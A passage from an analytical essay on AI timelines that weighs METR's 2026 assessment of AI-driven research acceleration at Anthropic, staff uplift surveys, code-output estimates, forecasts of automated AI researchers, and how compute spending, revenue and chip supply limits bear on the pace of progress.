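Once AI does all the research, doubling software quality doubles the research labour, so L rises in proportion to S. With C fixed, the growth rate is then proportional to S^(λα−β), so it rises over time only if λα is greater than β. Davidson and Houlden write this condition as r > 1, where r = λα/β, which means that each doubling of research effort has to more than double software quality.

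Loosely, if r is 1.2, doubling the effort makes the software 2.3 times as good. That supplies 2.3 times the labour for the next round, which improves the software by a factor of 2.7. If r is 0.8, the software improves by a factor of 1.74 in the first round and 1.56 in the second, and the gains keep shrinking.

The evidence on r comes from past improvements in software. The compute needed to train a language model to a fixed standard has halved about every 8 months (with a 95% interval of 5 to 14), and the cost of running a model of a given quality has halved about every 3.6 months. Forethought uses a figure between the two, 6 months. Research effort seems to have grown more slowly than software efficiency, which suggests that r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden adjust for the limits on experiment compute and for AI researchers getting smarter as well as more numerous. They estimate that r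 is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and that there is about a 60% chance that progress accelerates, at least initially.

Their simulation starts when a company could replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. They expect this to speed up software progress by a factor of 8, give or take a factor of 4. They give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. They estimate that software could improve by another 6 to 16 powers of ten before reaching its limits, but admit this is largely guesswork.

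Most of the three years comes from the initial jump. In this model software supplies half of normal AI progress, so software improving 8 times as fast gives four ordinary years of progress in one, even if r is exactly 1 and the pace never rises again. The loop adds little at the median. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the time needed for the next by 2^(p(1/r−1)), where p is λα. If p is 0.3 (picked for illustration) and r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before, and ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, shorten the doubling time by only 29%. At r = 3.6 they would shorten it by nearly 80%, so uncertainty about r matters mostly for the extreme outcomes.

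Anthropic hasn't reached the starting point of that simulation. While people still do part of the work, better software increases total research labour less than proportionally, so the loop is weaker than the equation implies. Progress can still speed up for a while just because AI takes over more tasks each year, so a doubled pace at Anthropic doesn't show that r is above 1.

### Experiments and training runs

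Researchers must test most ideas to find out whether they work, and tests need chips. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, suggests that the speed of AI research is roughly proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, at least for increases of less than about thirtyfold. Under that formula, if staff worked ten times as fast with the same chips, research would progress about 3.5 times as fast.

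The formula never runs into a ceiling. If experiments were a strict bottleneck, extra labour would stop helping altogether once every chip was busy, and Davidson and Houlden flag their own version of this assumption as an important one. On the other side, better algorithms also make experiments cheaper. Between 2012 and 2017, the compute needed to run an image-recognition system of fixed quality fell by a factor of 18, so a fixed stock of chips could do many more tests of that size. (Researchers who want to learn about frontier models may need the tests to grow along with the models, which would use up some of the gain.)

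In practice the stock of chips is growing too. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that compute is growing about 3x a year. With Greenblatt's exponent, that growth alone multiplies research input by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, each year.

Training time is the other limit. A new algorithm helps with research only after someone has trained a model that uses it, which can take months. A company that doubles its training efficiency can train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time, but it can't get the full benefit of both. Davidson and Houlden tried a version in which the company uses part of its progress to shorten training runs, and their broad conclusion still held. The AI Futures Project added retraining to its own model in August 2026, which made the fastest scenarios less likely.

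### What METR found

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, about 11 weeks. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The evaluators had seen benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute by area, records of algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents and internal surveys, and they had interviewed about 15 key staff. The unreleased models included three that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

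METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3x to 3x. The capabilities index gave an estimate of 1.9x, with an interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. METR's range is wider because METR also allowed for the index being a poor measure, a possibility that a statistical interval can't cover.

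METR had not expected this finding. It had reasoned, according to the German text of uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that diminishing returns and the dependence on compute made a marked acceleration unlikely unless some other input had grown remarkably. Most of the METR staff on the project came to accept the doubling, though some disagreement remained.

METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is much less certain than its finding that training compute was not the cause. Better ideas, better data and better use of existing chips could also have contributed, and METR acknowledges that it could have overestimated by neglecting such non-AI causes. The 80% figure also applies only to October 2026. METR thought other causes probably played a large role in the speed-up of late 2025, so AI's share of the whole year's extra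 progress must be lower.

If AI contributed little in late 2025 but most of the acceleration a year later, its contribution is growing fast, and a forecast that assumes the pace will stay at 2x is conservative. But if METR has mistaken some lasting non-AI improvement for help from AI, the pace may indeed stay at 2x.

METR also looked for things that might stop the acceleration. It saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis and the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative in a full report of about 100 pages.

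Anthropic's own figures had been rising all year. In April, it wrote in the Mythos Preview system card (a report that accompanies a new model) that AI's contribution was "well short" of doubling its pace. In August, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, Benzinga reported. The September system card for Opus 5.5 gave an acceleration of at least 1.5x, according to thezvi, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7x. METR's figure was 1.9x, partly because it could include unreleased models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also reviewed the August risk report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration at the time.

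### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic employees estimated a much larger gain from AI than the index showed. The Indian Express reports that those using the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, about double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. It is unclear why the company is only going twice as fast if its employees get 12 times as much done.

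Part of the answer may be that the number is wrong. Most of the replies came from informal polls on Slack, and METR called them very weak evidence, according to Infobae. In an earlier trial, METR let experienced open-source developers use AI on a random selection of their tasks. The early-2025 tools made those tasks take 19% longer, yet the developers believed AI had sped them up by about 20%.

Inexperience with the tools explains some of that, and the tools are much better now. But when METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, it had trouble measuring their effect. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and developers who ran several agents at once couldn't give reliable times for each task. The raw results showed some evidence of a speed-up. METR thought developers had probably become faster since early 2025, but that its data were very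 weak evidence of how much.

In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the internal survey's sample size, its coarse questions and the way they were framed. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk.

Even an accurate answer would need interpreting, because "productive" can mean several things. An engineer might use Claude to build a web page for monitoring experiments in a twentieth of the time it would take by hand. But if the engineer would never have built the page by hand, it probably wasn't worth much. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt asks for a stricter measure, which he calls serial labour acceleration. An acceleration of 4x means Anthropic would benefit as much from its AI as from having every employee work four times as fast without AI, including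 in meetings and when thinking.

Greenblatt was responding to the Mythos Preview system card, which reported a 4x productivity gain based on a staff survey. His own guess at the time was about 1.55x, but he also worked out how a true 4x gain would affect Anthropic's pace.

With experiment compute unchanged, staff who work 4 times as fast make research 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Better algorithms supply perhaps two-thirds of AI progress, while the other third comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. AI progress overall is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or just under 1.8, times as fast. To double the overall pace, staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast.

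If staff really worked 12 times as fast, overall progress would be about 3 times as fast, at the top of METR's range. By the same formula, an AI-caused speed-up of 1.7x in overall progress requires research to go about 2.05 times as fast, which requires staff to work about 3.7 times as fast. On those numbers, the employees overstated their speed-up about threefold.

The exponents are too uncertain to show that the staff overstated their speedup, though. Greenblatt considers any exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour at least somewhat plausible. To explain a 1.7x pace, the staff would need to be only 2.8 times as fast if the exponent is 0.7, but 11 times as fast if it is 0.3, which is nearly what they said. A company whose research depends mostly on chips could have very productive employees and still not progress very quickly.

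Anthropic seemed to believe something like this in April. It estimated that doubling overall progress through this channel would take about ten times the uplift it was seeing, or around 40x if the survey's 4x is the starting point. Greenblatt was very sceptical and put the equivalent figure from the AI Futures Project's model at about 8x. If METR is even roughly right about the doubling and AI's share of it, 40x was far too high, since nobody at Anthropic was claiming an average uplift close to that in October.

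### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa tried to estimate uplift without relying on people's own reports of their productivity. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI didn't help with the other half, a standard economic formula (Cobb-Douglas) gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

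The formula assumes a particular relationship between code and everything else. If code is nearly useless without more thinking, doubling the code should help less than the formula implies. Kwa found that this hardly changes the answer, because researchers choose how to spend their time. Where code adds little, they spend less time coding, so they could produce 8 times as much code only if AI had made each hour of coding enormously faster. That speedup would free a lot of time for thinking.

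| How easily code replaces other work | Code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| Easily (elasticity 2) | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The rows agree partly by luck, because the answer is least sensitive to the elasticity when code output has risen by e², about 7.4 times, and Anthropic's figure was 8.

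A bigger worry is that AI writes longer code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. If AI has made Anthropic's code 1.83 times as long, which is the central estimate, real output rose only about 4.4 times. Kwa combined that with a version of the model in which AI speeds up routine code more than important code, and got an uplift of between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also be writing code for fun, or writing code they barely need. People at METR, for example, had started to make things like diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on each other.

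Kwa considered about 2.5x a reasonable central estimate from coding agents alone, but noted that some METR colleagues disagreed. In Greenblatt's formula, 2.5x makes research about 1.65 times as fast and overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. Kwa's estimate is for the spring, so the figure could plausibly be higher in the autumn. It is based on counts of code rather than benchmark scores and, like nearly everything else on this subject, depends on Anthropic's account of its own code.

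### A simple forecast from uplift

In August 2026, three months before METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project began to forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder mainly from coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. The group had used METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

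The simplest version needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's estimates were that coding uplift was 2x, that the quantity (uplift − 1) was doubling every 5 months, and that the Automated Coder would arrive at an uplift of about 20x. The group subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. The help therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19/1) ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

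Twenty-one months from August 2026 is May 2028. If present uplift were only 1.5x, it would need to double one more time, moving the date five months later. Setting the threshold at 32x, the median in the group's full model, adds about three and a half months. The doubling time matters more, since the Automated Coder arrives in 15 months if uplift doubles every 3.5 months and in 30 if it doubles every 7.

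This makes bias in the surveys less of a problem. If employees always report three times as much extra help as they really get, the surveys overstate the help but still give the right doubling time. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the extra help (the amount above 1x) grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

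October's 12x figure fits the faster estimate. Between 4x in the spring and 12x in the autumn, the help doubled about 1.9 times in six or seven months, again roughly once every 3.5 months. The comparison is crude because a Slack poll and a staff survey may not measure the same thing. Employees who constantly hear about acceleration may also have become more generous in their answers, which would look the same in the results as a real increase in uplift.

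### The November forecasts

METR's report made the August forecast out of date almost immediately. Lifland and colleagues estimated that the report implied an AI-caused speed-up of 1.7x. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given that a probability of under 4%. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) That pace was also about five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the fast scenario that members of the group had published in 2025. Until then, actual progress had been slower than in the scenario.

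Without a deliberate slowdown, all of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The group tried several extrapolations to check the new date:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Recent growth in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Any further speed-up from automation |
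| Self-reported labour uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 | Further automation, and exaggeration by staff |
| Anthropic's graph of how far it has automated its research tasks continues | Late 2027 | Any further speed-up from automation |
| Each index point keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 | A firm figure for how much AI helped a year ago |
| Tom Davidson's toy model of the software loop | Some time in 2027 | The chance that the loop fades, since the model assumes it doesn't |
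| The full AI Futures model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | The chance that the model is wrong in some way that no run captures |

Several of the rows are conservative because they assume that AI won't speed up research any more than it already does. The first row requires only that the recent pace continue. This makes the result more striking than a forecast that depends on an intelligence explosion.

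The six rows are not independent, however. They all rely on measurements or self-reports from inside Anthropic, and several use METR's estimate directly. If the index overstates the acceleration, the dates in several rows are too early. The extrapolation from self-reports depends least on the index and gives the latest date, even though self-reports are the evidence most prone to exaggeration.

The February 2027 figure deserves the least weight. The group got it by keeping only the runs of its model in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. With Kokotajlo's settings, that would leave fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs. Those runs share some unusual features. For example, AI had typically matched the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2x in May, the predicted date moved later. The group had some ideas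 about why its model had missed the acceleration but reached no strong conclusion, so the model's new predictions are doubtful too.

Evidence on AI's research taste is mixed. The group's August update mentioned early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, although only on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic says in its essay *When AI builds itself* that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still well behind them at choosing goals. METR's staff would presumably agree, since they found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. A company could therefore speed up its research a great deal by having AI carry out experiments and still need its human researchers.

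A faster pace alone can't account for the size of the group's revision. Kokotajlo's August median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was about the end of 2028, some 26 months after METR's report. If he had assumed no help from AI, a lasting 1.7x speed-up would cut those 26 months to about 15, which gives early 2028. But he had assumed a good deal of help, so the faster pace saves less time than that. A forecast comfortably within 2027 also requires inferring that today's models are closer to the milestone than they seemed.

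Greenblatt made the same distinction in the spring. He said that if he became convinced Anthropic's staff really were 4 times as fast, his median estimate for the arrival of the Automated Coder would drop from 4 years away to about 1.3. Almost all of that change would come from realising how far along the models already were, and very little from expecting faster progress from the same starting point. AI assistance does speed up research, but on this view an outsider who learns the size of the speedup should treat it mostly as evidence of how advanced the models already are.

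A large speed-up is much weaker evidence that AI is close to replacing researchers if companies have simply learned to use mediocre AI research assistants very well. A company that runs thousands of agents and checks their results automatically might double its pace with models that would be very bad at running a research programme. METR's interviewees said the gains came mainly from AI assistance, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

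### One company's pace

A speed-up at Anthropic could matter even if no other company has sped up, because only one company has to build superintelligence. OpenAI has said it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, but METR has not examined OpenAI's pace in the same way. Anyone forecasting from Anthropic's numbers assumes either that Anthropic is leading or that the other companies are moving at a similar pace.

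The 1.9x acceleration is also measured against Anthropic's own past pace, which may have been unusually slow. If a leading company would normally have improved 20% faster than Anthropic did before October 2025, the acceleration relative to that normal pace is about 1.6x. This correction wouldn't change how good the models are now or how fast they have improved since October 2025, so it weakens the claim that AI caused a doubling more than it weakens a forecast that extends the recent trend.

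The index's reliance on well-specified tasks is a harder problem, because the index could be rising twice as fast while the ability to pick good research questions improves at its old rate. METR also lists evidence pointing the other way, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen further and that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. The index is probably a fair guide for the Automated Coder. Superintelligence also requires the ill-defined abilities, so a forecaster shouldn't move its expected date forward by the same proportion without separate evidence about them.

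Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, while METR could only disclose that it had done so and whether the conclusions depended on what was missing. They did. METR wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. The details were commercially sensitive, he argued, and might give other companies a road map for going faster. (If that's true, the hidden evidence includes methods that work, which is itself some reason to believe in the acceleration.)

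There are still reasons to trust METR's assessment. Its staff started out doubtful, and it takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic's August risk report understated the company's pace, so Anthropic probably wasn't trying to exaggerate it, even though it was about to sell shares to the public and might have wanted to look fast. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. His agreement is some evidence for METR's assessment because he has seen the redacted material, though he is not a neutral judge.

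Outside checks on Anthropic may get easier. In October the company gave six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk-assessment teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can demand only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question.

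METR's uncertainty about the pace translates into a wide range of dates. If AI accounts for 80% of the change on a logarithmic scale, an overall acceleration of 1.3x to 3x means that AI caused an acceleration of about 1.2x to 2.4x. A milestone 36 months away at the old pace would then be 15 to 29 months away, with a central estimate of 21, if the speed-up stayed constant. Forecasters who had already allowed for some help from AI should shorten their estimates by less.

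McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its precautions to what its AI can do. The policy treats a doubling of overall progress as a "dramatic acceleration", and Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed that line. The analysis would be most useful for forecasting if it included a monthly estimate of how much of the pace is due to AI. If AI's speed-up rose from 1.2x in May to 1.7x in November, for example, the added speed would have more than tripled in half a year, from 20% to 70%. The same growth over the next half-year would put the overall speed-up above 3x.

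## Spending on data centres and the revenue of AI companies

METR found that growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. Compute still matters, because even the older, slower pace depended on companies using several times as much of it each year. Superintelligence should arrive sooner if customers and investors pay for more chips than forecasters assumed, and later if they stop paying. The size of the effect depends on how quickly companies can turn that money into working chips and how much more capable those chips make their models.

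### What the money buys

An AI company gets money from customers and investors and spends much of it on chips, buildings and electricity. It uses the chips to train models, run experiments and answer customers' requests. Better models attract more customers, whose payments help fund more chips.

A shortage of chips can also hold back revenue. Todd reported that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, which would be an 81-fold increase over a year. He thought this pace was unlikely to last, because there wasn't enough compute to serve that many customers and there was a limit to how much Anthropic could raise its prices.

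80,000 Hours estimates that spending on training grows 2.5x a year. Chips get about 1.3x faster each year and companies gain roughly another 1.3x by adapting them to AI, so training compute grows a little over 4x a year. By about 2028, the final training run for a leading model might cost $6 billion, on a cluster of chips that costs $60 billion. The run costs less than the cluster because it uses the chips for only a few months of their working life.

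Each further step in ability takes several times as much compute as the one before. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues from this that American companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than one might expect. A rough estimate of how much less comes from the growth of effective compute, which is about 12x a year on 80,000 Hours' figures. At that pace, multiplying training compute by k is worth

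12 × log(k) / log(12) months

of progress. Doubling the compute gains 3.3 months, once. Halving it loses 3.3 months, and giving up nine-tenths of it loses about 11. The formula leaves out the experiments that the chips could have run, so it understates what a lasting change would do.

The ability of AI models hasn't closely followed spending from year to year. In late 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the basic training stage produced little improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Most of the progress during that time came from reasoning and other later stages of training. Basic training then produced a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that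 this pattern is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text.

One METR staff member, writing in a personal capacity, said that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research seemed to come from using compute more efficiently rather than having more of it. That may change because, according to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning now uses most of companies' training compute. Reinforcement learning can no longer grow by taking chips from other uses, so money is a tighter limit than it was in 2025.

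### Capital spending and the wait for chips

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together reported just under $300 billion of capital spending in 2025 (about $131 billion by Amazon, $91 billion by Alphabet and $72 billion by Meta). In January and February 2026 they told investors to expect a combined $490 billion to $520 billion in 2026, about 1.7 times as much. Microsoft spends on a similar scale, but its financial year ends in June, so its annual figures cover a different period. The totals also include spending on things other than data centres, such as Amazon's warehouses.

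These sums are enormous, but they give no reason to think compute will grow faster than expected. A forecaster who extrapolates AI progress already assumes that spending on training will grow 2.5x a year and that the total stock of AI compute will triple. A 1.7x rise in capital spending is compatible with that, because AI takes a growing share of the spending and each dollar normally buys more computation than the year before.

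If the companies instead end up with 20% more training compute than a forecaster assumed, later milestones arrive a little under a month earlier by the formula above. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project reported a surprise of this kind in August 2026. He had become more bullish about AI capital spending since December, when the group last updated its model's input data.

Spending can also be a misleading measure of computation when prices change. Todd, writing in the spring of 2026, notes that the price of renting compute had been falling by around 30% a year but rose by 30% in the previous four months. A company that spent 30% more over those months rented no more computation than before. He reads the rise as a possible sign of near-term acceleration, since AI that does more valuable work makes the chips that run it more valuable too. An H100 chip cost about $2 an hour to rent and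 could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, so the price had plenty of room to rise. But a single popular product could also push up the price for a few months, and Todd allows that Anthropic's coding tools may have done so.

The wait for new data centres limits the effect further. 80,000 Hours says Google, Microsoft and Meta are already paying for clusters that could train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute in 2028, so much of the spending happens about two years before the compute is used. Forecasters who expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027 think companies will build it with chips they have already bought or ordered. On their view, a data centre announced today will probably open too late to affect that milestone, though it could still affect how quickly superintelligence follows. Companies can get compute sooner by outbidding each other for existing chips or by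 dropping a product, as OpenAI did with its video app Sora.

### Counting revenue

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Customers don't usually pay for a model that is no use to them. But revenue figures depend on who calculates them and what method they use.

In September 2026 many outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $70 billion. Axios reported in October that this figure had been adjusted upward to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Without the adjustment it was about $50 billion. The Wall Street Journal also reported about $50 billion for the end of November and said that the figure had hardly changed in two months. OpenAI maintains that its revenue is growing rapidly.

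The way an AI company records sales through partners can make a large difference to its reported revenue. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an OpenAI model and the cloud company passes on $20 (both numbers are invented), OpenAI can record either $100 of sales and $80 of costs or just the $20 it receives. Either method can be legitimate, but comparing one company's $100 with another's $20 makes the first look five times as large.

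The Next Web reported a third figure, revenue of $10 billion for OpenAI's third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. That is an annual rate of only $40 billion, but it averages the whole quarter, so if revenue was rising, it would be lower than a rate based on the end of the quarter. OpenAI also made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion that quarter. It spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned, and investors had to cover the difference.

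Anthropic started with much less revenue than OpenAI and grew faster. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) gives Anthropic's annualized revenue as $1.4 billion in March 2025, $3 billion in May and nearly $4.5 billion in July. According to Todd, Anthropic's revenue grew about 10x a year over several years, while OpenAI's grew 3x to 4x a year.

When two companies grow at different constant rates, the growth rate of their combined revenue rises each year. For example, if one company has $10 billion of revenue growing 3.5x a year and another has $1 billion growing 10x, their combined revenue grows 4.1x in the first year, 4.9x in the second and 6.4x in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. The real totals look similar. Todd puts frontier revenue growth at 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and an annualized 8x in early 2026. By the end of September,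 80,000 Hours put growth for 2026 at 5.5x.

In the spring, Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep growing 10x a year after it caught up with OpenAI, or slow to OpenAI's rate because it had no more market share to take. Continued 10x growth would be a true acceleration for the industry. OpenAI's revenue was flat in the autumn, but customers may have moved to Anthropic, so this doesn't answer the question. Still, growth of 5.5x is well above the 4x that Kokotajlo had named in advance as a reason to shorten his timeline, so by his own rule he should have shortened it somewhat.

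80,000 Hours makes a very simple forecast by extrapolating the revenue of frontier AI companies, which was about $100 billion a year in the autumn and has grown at least threefold a year for more than four years. If that continues, revenue will reach $10 trillion a year around 2030, or in a little over two and a half years if it grows 5.5-fold a year. AI that earned so much would probably be able to do most remote work. The $10 trillion figure is an order-of-magnitude guess, chosen because it is just under a tenth of the world's output, while white-collar wages are about a quarter of that output.

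### Predicting the Automated Coder from revenue

The AI Futures Project uses revenue more carefully, as one of three ways to work out how capable an Automated Coder would have to be. The other two are coding uplift and METR's time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added revenue to the project's model in August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

They start from the observation that the leading AI developer's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. If a company earns R₀ today, its revenue after the index has risen by x points should be

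R = R₀ × 10^(x/15)

They then guess how much the leading company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder, and find the index score at which the formula gives that revenue. The model predicts when the index will reach that score.

Suppose the leading company earns $50 billion and would earn $1 trillion with an Automated Coder. Its revenue would have to grow twentyfold, which corresponds to a rise of 19.5 points in the index. At August's rate of about 15 points a year, that would take 16 months. If the right threshold is $3 trillion, the index would have to rise by 26.7 points, which would take 21 months.

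The forecast links revenue to AI ability instead of just extending a past trend, so it can account for changes in the pace of AI development. In the model, slower data-centre construction slows the growth of both the ability index and revenue, while AI that speeds up research makes both grow faster.

At 15 points a year, the historical ratio of tenfold growth for every 15 points implies tenfold growth every year. The group expects growth to slow soon, however, and uses a median of 5x to 7x for the current rate. At 6x a year, growing from $50 billion to $1 trillion takes 20 months instead of 16. OpenAI's accounting matters less, since starting from $70 billion instead of $50 billion saves a little over two months at 6x.

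Lifland and colleagues give coding uplift more weight than revenue, mainly because they have a better idea of how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than of how much it would earn. Revenue depends on many things besides coding ability. A company can increase it by raising its margins or by moving chips from research to serving customers. Moving chips would slow research while making the company look closer to the milestone. But revenue measures economic value more directly than a Slack poll of engineers does.

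Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same date, since he had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied. He took this as some reason for confidence, but it is a fairly weak one. All three methods feed the same model and share its assumptions about how fast effective compute will grow, and the group admits that its members may have unconsciously picked inputs that suited their existing views. In November, when Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts into 2027, none of the extrapolations they summarised used revenue.

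### Limits around 2030

80,000 Hours argues that companies can keep up the current growth in compute until about 2028, but probably not far beyond 2030. Another hundredfold increase after that would cost trillions of dollars. Companies could afford it if AI were earning trillions, but they couldn't get the chips immediately.

TSMC in Taiwan makes all of the leading AI chips. Its most advanced production lines used to make mostly phone chips, so AI companies could grow quickly by taking over that capacity. AI chips already use about half of it. After one more doubling they will use all of it, and growth will then depend on how fast TSMC can build factories, which all need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Even at maximum output, ASML might only make enough machines for world chip production to grow 20% a year from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year,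 total compute will grow by 1.2 × 1.3, or a bit over 50% a year, compared with growth of 3x to 5x a year recently.

Electricity could become a problem at about the same time. If AI chips keep selling at the current rate, they will use 4% or more of American electricity by 2028. A further tenfold increase by 2030 would take that to 40%, which would require new power stations.

80,000 Hours estimates that if compute grew only 50% a year, progress that used to take two years would take three to five. The lower end roughly matches a case in which algorithmic efficiency still grows 3x a year. Effective compute then grows 4.5x a year instead of 12x, which is 60% of the old pace on a logarithmic scale, so two years of progress would take 3.3. But growth in efficiency could also slow, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. If it fell to 1.7x a year, the same progress would take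 more than five years. 80,000 Hours suggests five to seven years if growth in the number of researchers slows sharply as well.

This is why it places more of the probability before the slowdown. Suppose a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving in each year at today's pace, if it hasn't arrived already. It then has a 49% chance of arriving in 2027, 2028 or 2029. Its chance of arriving in 2030, 2031 or 2032 would be 25% if the pace continued, but only 12% if progress slowed to 40% of today's pace. A forecast made this way has a large hump before 2030 and a long, low tail afterwards.

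The limits may be less strict than this. TSMC has spent only about $150 billion on new plant in the last five years, and with trillions in AI revenue it could spend far more. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so AI companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it. AI that does research could also make up for a shortage of researchers. 80,000 Hours "very roughly" estimates a 40% chance of transformative AI in the next few years, a 30% chance of a slower route to it before 2036, and a 30% chance of everything else, but adds that these estimates can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

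A coming slowdown makes investment in the next two years more valuable than the simple formula implies. If progress is about to fall to 40% of its present pace, three months of work left unfinished before the slowdown will take a company seven and a half months after it. The slowdown makes little difference to someone who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, before any of these limits take effect.

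### The fall in AI shares

Investors became much less enthusiastic in the autumn of 2026. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index full of technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, leaving it about 12% below its October record. Chip companies did worse, and the main index of their shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. According to Reuters, investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

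A fall in share prices leaves existing chips in place, but it can reduce the number that companies buy later by making it more expensive to raise money. Companies that lose money are the most exposed, and OpenAI's third-quarter results show how much it depends on investors. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta can pay for a lot from their profits, which were $62 billion to $100 billion each in 2024, but Alphabet and Meta's planned spending for 2026 exceeded those profits.

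If the fall causes spending on training to double over one year instead of growing 2.5x, companies would end up with 80% of the compute they would otherwise have had. By the earlier formula, that would set them back by about a month. Because data centres take time to build, most of the delay would come in 2028 or later. A collapse in which investment stopped growing for several years would matter far more and would add to the supply limits around 2030, but nothing on that scale had happened by early December. Anthropic went public on 19 November, during the fall, and raised $81 billion, which would more than pay for a $60 billion cluster.

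Share prices are also weak evidence about how close superintelligence is. They respond to interest rates and elections as well as expected profits, and competition from free models could keep profits low even if AI became extremely capable. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance of superintelligence before 2030, and thinks a fall like this was 50% likely if superintelligence arrives before then and 60% likely if it doesn't. The forecast should drop to about 22%, and even that reduction may be too large.

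Investors' optimism adds little evidence about AI progress, because most shareholders are reading the same benchmark results as everybody else. Someone who has already updated on METR's report shouldn't update again on the optimism of investors who read the same report. Some investors do have private information. A cloud company that has tested an unreleased model may order chips because of what it saw, and that order is evidence. Investors' belief matters more as a cause of progress, since the chips they pay for will train models even if they are wrong about AI.

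### A six-week delay worth two or three days

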